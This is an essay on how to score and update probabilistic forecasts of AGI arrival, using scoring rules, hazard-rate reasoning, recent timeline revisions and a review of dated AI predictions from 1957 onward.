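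When a question has only two possible outcomes, the Brier and logarithmic scores always rank two forecasters the same way, but with more than two outcomes the rankings can differ. Suppose forecaster C gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2030, 60% in the 2030s and nothing later, while D gives 35%, 33% and 32%. If AGI arrives in 2029, C has the better logarithmic score because C gave the higher probability to what happened. D has the better Brier score, 0.63 to C's 0.72 (lower is better) when the squared errors for all three periods are added, because C put so much probability on the 2030s. Bickel prefers the logarithmic score, partly because it is the only one whose rankings always match the likelihood ratio.

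However, the logarithmic score gives no credit for being close. Someone who was certain of 2030 does as badly when AGI comes in 2031 as when it comes in 2090. An alternative from weather forecasting, the continuous ranked probability score, adds up the Brier penalties for every possible deadline. For a forecaster who is certain of one date, the total equals the size of the error, so the person who said 2030 would be penalised one year if AGI came in 2031 and sixty years if it came in 2090.

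### One event with many deadlines

Nobody can repeat the contest between A and B five times, because whether AGI arrives by the end of 2027 will be settled only once. AGI may well fail to arrive by the end of each year from 2027 to 2031, but those five misses would not be independent.

Suppose A gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and B gives it 10%. If that year also passes without AGI, B leads by 90/50, or 1.8 to 1, up only slightly from 1.6 to 1 a year earlier. Multiplying the 2027 ratio (95/60) by the 2028 ratio would give B a lead of 2.9 to 1, but this counts 2027 twice, because no AGI by the end of 2028 already includes no AGI by the end of 2027.

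Different people's forecasts can also miss for the same reason. If five forecasters all extrapolated from the same trend in computing power and the trend broke, their five misses would be closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is even harder to establish. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock could measure it for political experts because each made many judgements in a project that ran for almost 20 years. The experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes of, say, an election, and Tetlock could check whether outcomes they rated at 10% happened about 10% of the time. This requires many forecasts. Even if a perfectly calibrated forecaster rated 100 independent events at 40%, the number that happened would typically differ from 40 by about five.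 An observer therefore can't check the calibration of someone who has made a single forecast about AGI.

### Sharpness

Calibration is not enough by itself, since a forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another can still be well calibrated. Brier gives ten actual forecasts of rain, for occasions on which it rained three times. Forecasting 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which were high on some occasions and low on others, scored 0.19.

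The constant 30% forecast lacks sharpness. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define sharpness as how concentrated a forecast is, which anyone can see before the outcome is known. They simulated four forecasters who each made 10,000 predictions. An ideal forecaster knew the current state of an imaginary atmosphere and gave exactly the right distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignored the current state and gave the same long-run distribution every time, with a spread about 40% wider. The other two made deliberate errors that roughly cancelled out. All four looked calibrated on a standard graphical check. Gneiting and colleagues conclude that a forecaster should aim to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated, and they recommend proper scoring rules because these take account of both.

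One of these rules penalizes an 80% interval by its width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. If one forecast for AGI runs from 2028 to 2060 and another from 2027 to 2032, and AGI arrives in 2030, the penalties are 32 for the wide interval and 5 for the narrow one. If AGI arrives in 2035, they are 32 and 35. The narrow interval can therefore miss by almost three years and still receive the lower penalty.

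The wide interval incurs 32 of its penalty on the day of publication, so its author can't claim to have risked nothing. But a reader can't simply favour the narrower forecast. Miller's forecast was as sharp as a forecast can be, and it failed. Sharpness is a virtue only if the forecaster is also calibrated, which nobody can check for a one-off event. Ord's interval for transformative AI, from 3 to 100 years, might be an evasion or might be as much as anyone can honestly say, and a reader can't tell which from the interval alone.

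### Predictions along the way

The obvious remedy is to ask forecasters for intermediate predictions as well, like Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast of when AI would reach a certain score on RE-Bench. With a few dozen such predictions, we could measure calibration. To be compared fairly, forecasters have to answer the same questions, because someone who picks easy ones will get a better score without being a better forecaster.

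A well-chosen intermediate prediction can also provide stronger evidence than a missed deadline. Suppose A's view of AI progress implies an 80% chance of some milestone by next summer, and B's view implies 30%. If AI reaches the milestone, the evidence favors A by 2.7 to 1; if not, it favors B by 3.5 to 1. A 2027 without AGI would favor B by only 1.6 to 1, so either milestone result would be stronger evidence, and it would come sooner.

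A sceptic can object that success on such predictions may not carry over to AGI. Test scores might follow a smooth trend that is easy to extrapolate, while AGI depends on whether machines that pass tests can also do the jobs the tests are supposed to represent. Shafer's principles for testing by betting support this objection. If a forecaster has held up against a certain kind of bet, we may expect the forecaster to hold up against similar bets in future, but the principle does not extend to new kinds of bet, and a bet on the arrival of AGI is not very similar to a bet on next year's test scores.

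How much the objection matters depends on what the rivals predicted. If A and B both gave the milestone 80%, the likelihood ratio is 1, and A's success is no evidence about which of them is right about AGI. If B gave it 30%, B's picture of AI progress has done worse than A's, and B can't dismiss this by saying that the milestone isn't AGI. When a milestone is something any AGI must be able to do, such as ordinary office work, a year in which AI can't do it is a year without AGI, so missing the milestone means missing AGI too. If AI does reach the milestone, there may still be some further obstacle to AGI. B should say what that obstacle is before AI reaches the milestone, because otherwise B can keep inventing new ones.

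Forecasters can make their probabilities easier to judge by publishing conditional forecasts, for instance 60% for AGI by 2030 if AI reaches a given milestone next year and 15% if it doesn't. The forecast then includes the link between the milestone and AGI, so readers can see how much the forecaster thinks each result should matter.

### How much waiting can prove

If a forecaster makes no other predictions, there is a limit to how much anyone can learn from AGI's failure to arrive. Suppose the forecaster gave a probability F to arrival by a certain date and a rival gave G. If the date passes without AGI, the likelihood ratio in the rival's favour is (1 − G)/(1 − F). This ratio is largest for a rival who gave 0%, when it equals 1/(1 − F). It therefore can't exceed 2 to 1 when the forecaster's median date passes, and it can't reach 10 to 1 until the forecaster's 90% date has passed. Non-arrival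 counts heavily against a forecast only once non-arrival was very improbable under that forecast, which is much like Cournot's principle with a looser threshold.

The 90% date is therefore the one to look up. For an Automated Coder, Kokotajlo's was April 2030 and Lifland's was October 2070. If development goes ahead at full speed and no Automated Coder appears, there could be strong evidence against Kokotajlo's forecast within four years, but not against Lifland's for more than forty. It would take about a century to get such evidence against Ord's forecast of transformative AI.

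A forecaster can get this protection by taking any distribution, reducing every probability in it by a tenth, and putting the freed 10% on "never". If AGI arrives, this raises the forecaster's logarithmic penalty by only 0.11. AGI's continued absence, meanwhile, can never favour a rival forecast by more than 10 to 1. Someone who honestly thinks that AGI may be impossible would publish the same numbers, so putting 10% on "never" does not prove bad faith.

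The limit applies only while AGI has not arrived. An early arrival can suddenly count heavily against a forecast, and it counts most against those that gave it the least probability. If AGI arrived before the end of 2027, the evidence would favour A by 40 to 1 over someone who had given that outcome 1%. Forecasts that put a lot of probability on late dates or on "never" are hard to discredit by waiting, whether their authors are known as believers or as sceptics.

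Evidence can count against a forecast distribution, though less decisively than against a fixed date. A single miss refutes Miller's prediction, whereas it weakens a forecast like A's by an amount that anyone can calculate in advance and compare with the effect on a rival's forecast. But AGI can arrive only once, and until it does, each year without it adds only a little evidence. Critics who want stronger evidence will have to look for it in the forecaster's other predictions.

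## How far a forecast should move when the date passes

When a year ends without AGI, a forecaster who publishes new numbers will usually give later dates than before. The forecaster has to make part of this change, though critics often see it as evasion. Anyone who has the original forecast can calculate how large that part should be.

### Deleting the years that passed

The forecaster deletes the elapsed years from the distribution and scales up everything else until it adds up to 100% again. Let F(t) be the chance originally given to arrival by date t. If date s passes without AGI, the chance of arrival by t becomes

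(F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).

The top is the probability that the forecaster put between s and t, and the bottom is all the probability after s, including "never".

The invented forecast gives AGI a 6% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 14% chance in 2028, with a median at the end of 2031. If both years pass without AGI, the forecaster removes that 20% and divides every remaining probability by 0.8. The chance for 2029 rises from 12% to 15%, and the chance of "never" rises from 5% to 6.25%. Moving the whole 20% into 2029 would require a separate reason to expect AGI that year.

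The new median is about the middle of 2034, the date by which the old forecast reached 60%, halfway between 20% and 100%. Over two years of waiting, the median has moved about two and a half years later, even though the forecaster's opinion about AI hasn't changed. A median that stayed at 2031 would be harder to defend, because the forecaster would need new evidence that AI will arrive sooner than previously expected.

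The rule doesn't work for a dated prophecy. Miller had left no probability for dates after his twelve months, so once they had passed, applying the formula would have meant dividing zero by zero. His followers could not have derived the later date of October 22, 1844 from his original prediction, so they needed a new argument for it.

### How fast the median should retreat

The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. It determines how fast the median moves. At the median date m, the chance of still waiting is half what it was at the present date s. Moving s forward a little while keeping that relation gives

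speed of the median = hazard rate at s ÷ hazard rate at m.

Each year that passes without AI arriving moves the median later by less than a year if the forecaster expects the hazard rate to be higher by the median date than it is today, and by more than a year if the forecaster expects it to be lower.

Suppose a forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive within 20 years and considers every date in that period equally likely. The median date is ten years away. If a year passes without AGI, 19 years remain and the median is 9.5 years away, so the median date has moved half a year later.

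Another forecaster gives AI a 7% chance of arriving in each year, however many years have already passed without it. The median is always about 9.6 years away, because 0.93^9.6 is about 0.5, so the median date moves one year later with each year that AI doesn't arrive.

A third uses a Pareto distribution, which has a very long tail. With an exponent of 1, the chance of still waiting t years after the waiting began is proportional to 1/t. That chance halves whenever t doubles, so the median remaining wait always equals the time already waited. The median date therefore moves two years later for every year that passes without an arrival. The table assumes that the waiting began ten years before the first forecast.

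| Years since the first forecast | Median date, uniform over 20 years | Median date, 7% every year | Median date, Pareto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Year 10 | Year 9.6 | Year 10 |
| 5 | Year 12.5 | Year 14.6 | Year 20 |
| 10 | Year 15 | Year 19.6 | Year 30 |
| 15 | Year 17.5 | Year 24.6 | Year 40 |

All three forecasters started with almost the same median, and none of them has changed their mind. A critic therefore has to compare how far a forecaster's median has moved with the distribution that the forecaster published beforehand. If someone published the uniform forecast and their median then moves later by a whole year every year, it is moving twice as fast as that forecast implies.

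The same check works on real forecasts. If development proceeds at full speed and Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 passes without an Automated Coder, his new median should be his old 75% date, which must fall before his 90% date of April 2030. A later median would need a reason beyond the passing of time. Lifland's 75% date could be much later because his forecast has a far longer tail.

The median arrival date can also keep moving later without violating the martingale property, the rule that a rational forecaster expects a probability to stay the same on average. Small delays are likely, but a small chance of sudden arrival balances them.

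### When nobody knows the hazard rate

People joke that AI is always 20 years away, and forecasters do often place it 15 to 25 years ahead. A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard rate of about 2.7% to 4.5% a year will keep making such forecasts indefinitely. But keeping the rate constant requires being certain of it, and a long wait is a reason to doubt that it was ever that high.

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon imagined someone tossing a coin every year from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded AI as a field, to see whether AI would arrive that year. If the coin had a 10% chance of coming up "AI", the chance of 56 misses in a row was only 0.3%. With a 1% chance, 56 misses were to be expected. The long wait was therefore strong evidence against a high yearly chance of AI, but it hardly helped to decide between an expected wait of 200 years and one of two million. Sceptics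 who point to decades of failure have good reason to doubt that AI will arrive next year, but little reason to conclude that it never will.

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a hit when tossing a coin of unknown weight. Someone who starts out thinking every weight equally likely, and then sees n misses and no hits, should give the next toss a 1/(n + 2) chance of being a hit. The expected further wait behaves like the Pareto forecast above. Each miss makes a low hazard rate more believable, so the forecaster's estimate of the hazard rate falls even though the coin stays the same.

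Tom Davidson adapted Laplace's rule to AGI in 2021, in Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that his model treats each calendar year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance, which is far too high for AGI, so Davidson lets the forecaster choose a lower one. If the forecaster starts at one in 300, 64 years without AGI lower the chance for the next year only to one in 364. Under Laplace's rule, the same 64 years lower it from one in two to one in 66. The drop is much larger under Laplace's rule because early success was considered much more likely.

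The forecaster also has to decide what counts as a trial. If research effort matters more than time, a year with ten times the research might count as ten trials. The decades without AGI after 1956 would then be weak evidence about the 2020s, and a year without AGI now would be much stronger evidence than a year without it then. Davidson's central estimate, before considering how close AGI seemed, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

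### A fast theory and a slow theory

A forecaster may also be unsure which of two theories of AI progress is right. Suppose that AGI arrives within 10 years on the fast theory and within 100 years on the slow one, and that on each theory it is equally likely to arrive in any year of the period. If the forecaster gives each theory 50%, the chance of arrival in the first five years is half of 50% plus half of 5%, or 27.5%.

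Suppose five years pass without AGI. The chance of this was 50% under the fast theory and 95% under the slow one. Multiplying each by the starting confidence in that theory gives 0.25 and 0.475, so the probability that the fast theory is right is now 0.25/(0.25 + 0.475), or about 34%. If it is right, AGI must come in the next five years, because the period it allows ends then. The chance of arrival in those five years is therefore 34% from the fast theory plus 66% × 5/95 from the slow one, or about 38%.

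| Empty years | Confidence in the fast theory | Chance of arrival in the next five years | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 27.5% | Year 9 |
| 5 | 34% | 38% | Year 27.5 |
| 10 | 0% | 6% | Year 55 |

After five years without AGI, the forecaster's median date has moved more than 18 years later, yet the chance of AGI in the next five years has risen. A journalist comparing medians would correctly report a long postponement, while one comparing five-year chances would correctly report that the forecaster was more alarmed than ever.

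It can be rational to grow more worried as years pass without an arrival. For this forecaster, the chance of arrival in the next year doubles from 5.5% at the start to about 11% after nine years without one. When the tenth year also passes without one, the fast theory is ruled out and the chance drops to about 1%, so the growing worry has to stop then.

### Hope during a fruitless search

People find this sort of reasoning very difficult. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, tested it on 61 students in Massachusetts, 36 of them psychology undergraduates and 25 in their last years of high school. In one problem, there is an 80% chance that an assistant has put a letter in a desk, and if so, it is equally likely to be in any of eight drawers. The searcher opens one drawer, then three, then three more, and finds nothing. In the other,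 a tourist waits for a bus that has a 60% chance of still running. If it is running, it is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight.

In some versions, students judged long-term hope, the chance that the letter is in the desk at all or that the bus will come by midnight. In others, they judged short-term hope, the chance that the letter is in the next drawer or that the bus will come in the next five minutes. Some versions required numbers and others only the direction of change. Each student answered two problems that differed in story, kind of hope and kind of answer.

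A student who took part later found an easy solution, which is to treat the 20% chance that the letter is elsewhere as two extra drawers that nobody can open. After seven empty drawers, three equally likely places remain, and only one is in the desk. The chance that the letter is in the desk has therefore fallen from 80% to one in three, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to one in three.

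Only 12 of the 61 students gave answers in which long-term hope fell and short-term hope rose, and none gave a correct set of numbers. In about two-thirds of the answers, one of the two probabilities stayed fixed. One student wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others subtracted ten percentage points for each empty drawer. Falk and colleagues suspected that the students thought of a probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, rather than a description of what they knew. Statistics lessons may have made this worse, because the students had learned that past coin tosses don't affect the next one, and some applied the same rule to drawers.

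The researchers then drew a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, and tried again with 54 students. This time 18 solved the desk problem, but none of them solved the bus problem that followed. In a larger survey of 109 students in Jerusalem, 56% of the answers about the locked desk were correct, and again nobody solved the bus problem. Many readers who follow the reasoning about drawers will probably still make mistakes when the subject is AI.

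One of the chapter's examples is closer to the problem of preparing for AGI. The geneticist Raphael Falk was expecting a telephone call between 10 and 11 in the morning while he examined bottles of fruit flies. He had to put the flies to sleep with ether, and they would wake up and fly away if the call interrupted him. By half past ten, he was right to think the call was less likely to come at all, but also right to be more nervous about starting another bottle.

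Short-term hope doesn't always rise, though. Falk and colleagues also describe an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has searched, so she keeps choosing among all of them. After seven failed looks, the chance that the letter is in her desk is still 61%, but her chance of finding it on the next look has fallen from 10% to under 8%.

A forecaster who says that AGI is more likely in the next five years than it was in the last five should be able to say which possibilities the last five years ruled out. Suppose the forecaster expects AGI soon because of a theory that it needs an amount of computing power somewhere within a known range. Each increase that fails to produce AGI rules out part of that range, so the chance of AGI in the next few years can rise. If the theory is instead that someone might make a lucky discovery in any year, with the same chance each time, past failures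 don't make success more likely the next year. Unless there is other news, every year without AGI should then lower the forecaster's estimate of its chances in both the short and the long term.

### Naming the date when the theory is dead

If ten years pass without AGI, a forecaster who wants to save the fast theory can say that the ten years start now. Someone who does this every year can predict AGI within a decade forever. Readers can guard against this by asking the forecaster, before the period ends, by what date they would reject the fast theory if AGI had not arrived. A forecaster who never names a date is protecting the theory from being disproved, however carefully they rescale the probabilities within it.

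Many theories offered in good faith can't be ruled out on an exact date. If the fast theory gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving each year and the slow theory gives it 1%, the fast theory's probability will never reach zero, however many years pass without AGI. But if the two theories start out equally likely, it will fall below 10% after seven such years, and the forecaster can say so in advance. If the fast theory gives only 7% a year, this takes 36 years.

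The forecaster should set the date early, because a miss can make the next forecast vaguer. At the turn of 2026, a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would reduce its uncertainty. The reply was that it should on average, but that if progress looked slower the uncertainty might grow, with the probability "smeared out over more years in the right tail". This is reasonable, since a world with slower progress is harder to predict. But the new forecast may then be harder to test than the one that just failed, so readers should keep a record of the old one.

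### When progress counts for more than waiting

A few months without arrival is usually very weak evidence against a forecast. If a forecaster gave a 2% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive in a particular quarter and none did, their median moves only to the date by which they had previously put the chance of arrival at 51%. News about AI can easily move the forecast more than that.

No Automated Coder arrived in the first three months of 2026, yet the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was data from METR, a research group that measures the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kokotajlo had thought this horizon was doubling every 5.5 months and now thought it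 was doubling every 4. He had also expected an Automated Coder to need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but he cut this to one-year tasks because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A reader might accept the new doubling time but not the lower requirement, or the reverse, because the first rests on measurements that others can check and the second is mostly a judgement.

News can also push the date back before any deadline has passed, even when AI progress is speeding up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen fairly good arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, with time horizons perhaps reaching eight hours by August. Horizons did not reach that level, although they were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. Someone who had taken the very fast theory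 seriously still had to lower their confidence in it. Greenblatt concluded, in the version that Redwood Research published, that full automation of AI research before 2028 would now mostly require a large breakthrough that broke the trend. The careers charity 80,000 Hours describes a similar but wider swing, from scepticism about short timelines in 2025 to a rush of predictions in early 2026 that an intelligence explosion was imminent.

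By November 2026 the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast much further in response to the evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive inputs. At that time, Kokotajlo thought a superhuman AI researcher was as likely as not to arrive by the end of 2028. METR's estimate was the biggest reason the group switched to 2027.

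One of their methods extends the rule for empty years, which removes futures in which AGI has already arrived, by also removing those in which AI is now at the wrong stage. They simulated many futures with their model and kept only those that matched METR's estimate. In the remaining futures, the median arrival date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because this meant AI's contribution was growing less steeply than in most of the remaining futures.

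I would not give that February date much weight. A model that gave the observation less than a 4% chance may be wrong in other ways, and the few of its futures that match METR's estimate may do so by luck. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake and reached no strong conclusion. METR's estimate was also rough, since METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up between 1.3 and 3. Still, other methods that did not use the model gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the case for an earlier forecast doesn't depend on the model alone.

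Kokotajlo also uses a simpler method. He writes a detailed scenario of the future, later estimates how fast events are moving compared with it, and stretches or shrinks the remaining timeline to match. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and a later note raised the estimate to about 75%. At a steady 75%, an event that the scenario places 24 months after its start would take 32 months.

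This uses far more information than just the fact that AGI has not arrived. But any pace above zero produces a date. At 20% of the predicted pace, the same event would take ten years, and someone could still say the story was broadly right but running late. Kokotajlo's recipe does allow for events "veering off in a different direction entirely", and he could make it a real test by saying beforehand how slow the pace or how different the events would have to be for him to abandon the story.

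## Scoring the dated predictions from 1957 to Kurzweil's 2045

*AI 2027* came out in 2025, so most of its forecasts are only now coming due. Predictions from the 1950s and 1960s came due decades ago, and most of the famous ones were badly wrong. But fewer experts made them than people tend to assume, and a journalist may have invented one of the best-known quotations. Ray Kurzweil is unusual because he has kept the same two dates for over twenty years, and the earlier one is now three years away.

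### Four predictions for 1967

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of AI research, made four predictions for the next ten years in an address that Simon gave on November 14, 1957, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes them. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

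The chess prediction is the easiest to score. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, so it took 40 years instead of ten. The psychology prediction also failed, because most psychologists never wrote their theories as programs.

The other two predictions depend on words that Simon and Newell left undefined. People used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026, 59 years after the 1967 deadline. The theorem is important, but a human proposed it in the nineteenth century, and Simon had said "discover and prove". A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music in 1957, and "a competent judge" had told Simon that the results were aesthetically interesting. Whether the music prediction had come true by 1967 depends on how many critics had to praise the work, and how highly.

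Simon also said that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". Nobody can score this prediction, because it has no deadline.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once, and he was right about the ten years. In *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, Bellman (1958) advised people who want to be honoured as prophets in their own time never to make negative predictions. Simon and Newell (1958) summarised his view in *Letter to the Editor—Reply* as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

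Simon did not concede this. In Rapaport and Simon (1998), an exchange of emails from the year after Kasparov's defeat, he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That is far too generous, given what he predicted in 1957. He was right that a computer would beat the champion, but he missed the deadline, the boldest part of the prediction, by thirty years.

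### Claims about machines as capable as people

Other early predictions concerned general intelligence, which makes them closer to today's AGI forecasts.

| Forecaster | Claim | Latest date | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Herbert Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Wrong |
| I. J. Good, 1962 | A machine designs better machines, and science takes off | 1978 | Wrong |
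| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of AI "substantially solved" within a generation | The 1990s | Wrong |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | A machine as intelligent as an average person | 1978 | Wrong, if he said it |
| I. J. Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years | 2004 | Wrong |
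| Hans Moravec, 1988 | A $10 million computer with the power of a human brain | 2010 | Right about the hardware, on his estimate of the brain |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023, or 2030 at the outside | 2023 arguable, 2030 open |

Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Critics usually date the line to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which puts the deadline in 1980. Simon added that people would keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI.

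Even in context, Simon's prediction was wrong. He said that "technologically" machines could do any work, and that "economically" people would still do some of it. The economic claim relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people should do whatever they are least bad at relative to others, which holds even if machines are better at everything. The technological claim is separate, and it was wrong in 1980 regardless of what happened to jobs.

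The remark attributed to Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, is much less reliably sourced. In *Life* magazine in 1970, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot the article was about.

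None of this proves that Minsky didn't say it. He recalled believing at the time that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser could find no record of him endorsing that range before 1981. Minsky's own published words from 1967 are a better basis for scoring him than the 1970 quotation. He wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, his deadline was 1992 or 1997. He was clearly wrong, though by 14 to 19 years less than the *Life* quotation suggests.

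Good, the mathematician who wrote about an intelligence explosion, was closer to modern practice because he sometimes gave a range. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until about 1972 to 1989. This assumed that people would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. By 1970 he had moved the range to 1984 to 2004. Both ranges were too early and too narrow. His 1965 statement counts less against him because it only put the chance of arrival by 2000 above 50%. If he meant 60%, he gave the actual outcome a 40% chance, so the outcome favours a forecaster who gave arrival no chance by only 2.5 to 1.

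The roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated from the falling price of computing. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform ten trillion operations a second, and that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this before 2010. The fastest computer of 2010 was about 250 times as powerful, so a machine with a hundredth of its power would have been enough. People who remember Moravec as having predicted human-level AI in 2010 are mistaking his hardware forecast for a prediction about intelligence. But the hardware arrived without human-level AI, which counts against the view that enough computing power produces intelligence. Either his estimate of the brain's computing power was too low, or the software was a separate problem.

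Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote in 1993 that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without superhuman intelligence. However, Vinge predicted only the means to create it, so if it arrives in 2027 or 2028, people will be able to argue that the means existed in 2023. The 2030 bound will be easier to score once that year ends. If "surprised" meant a 10% chance of arrival after 2030 or never, then reaching the end of 2030 without superhuman intelligence would count heavily against him.

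### How common the early optimism was

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and tracked down the original sources of many predictions. He concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people who rely on the best-known quotations exaggerate it. Most early AI publications contained no forecast of human-level AI. Researchers who expected human-level AI to take a long time may have had less reason to write about it than Simon and Minsky did.

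Some people doubted the early forecasts at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the Dartmouth conference, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that the IBM 704, a computer of that era, could eventually read handwriting faster than a human. John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long they would have to wait, and "Will I live so long?" In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of AI research that Muehlhauser found largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser guesses that an outsider who spent more than 40 hours on the question in the 1960s would have sided with Shannon and Pierce, though he admits that he reads the old arguments already knowing how things turned out.

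The best evidence about ordinary experts is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. When asked how long it would take to build computers with adult human-level intelligence, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. If nobody had built such a computer by 2022, nearly 60% of them were wrong. But most of that 60% had expected it to take decades, and the 42% who said more than 50 years have not yet been shown to be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

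AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares this survey with six public predictions from before 1980. All six predicted a wait of less than 30 years, while the survey's median answer was 50 years. The comparison is rough because the survey seems to have offered no choices between 20 and 50, but it suggests that people who made public predictions were more optimistic than their colleagues.

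The AI enthusiasm of the early 1980s doesn't fit the story of repeated failed prophecy very well either. Companies spent heavily on AI, but Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mostly about "expert systems", programs that copied a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. The collection of forecasts he used contains only three published predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn their colleagues against raising expectations too high. So it's wrong to say that experts have promised AGI every decade since the 1950s.

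### Ninety-five timelines

The main attempt to study such predictions in bulk is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It draws on 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had collected from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI.

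Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. If the forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and if the source reported predictions from several experts, he used the median. He did not adjust dates for slightly weaker or stronger kinds of AI, since the collection had about as many of each. He used his own judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range or a final date.

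This makes the predictions comparable but discards a lot of information. Armstrong's rule would turn Vinge's interval of 2005 to 2030 into 2017, a failed prediction, even though the interval has not ended. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that predictions of "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up 50 years apart, although the people making them probably mean much the same.

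Armstrong and Sotala found that predicted dates for AI were commonly 50 years apart. They considered this strong evidence that experts were forecasting poorly, and were not surprised by it. Research on expertise suggests that people become good at judgements they make often and get quick feedback on, and AI forecasters get almost no feedback. Many forecasters also assumed that AI would come from steady work on faster computers. If it needed new ideas as well, its date would be as hard to predict as the date of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an example Armstrong and Sotala gave in 2012.

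The predictions clustered at 16 to 25 years ahead, a range that included 21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). One possible explanation is self-interest, since a forecaster who names a date 20 years away can claim to be working on something important and will probably retire before anyone can check. But an honest forecaster could also keep predicting a 20-year wait by assuming a constant hazard rate, meaning that AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already.

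The paper's most quoted finding, that experts did no better than amateurs, was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. It had a column for how each prediction was made, and 62 entries there were labeled "expert authority", meaning roughly that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained intuition. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read this as a list of experts, and they agree that it was an error. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were each classed as an expert on one occasion and a non-expert on another.

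Armstrong then sorted the forecasters again by what they did for a living.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
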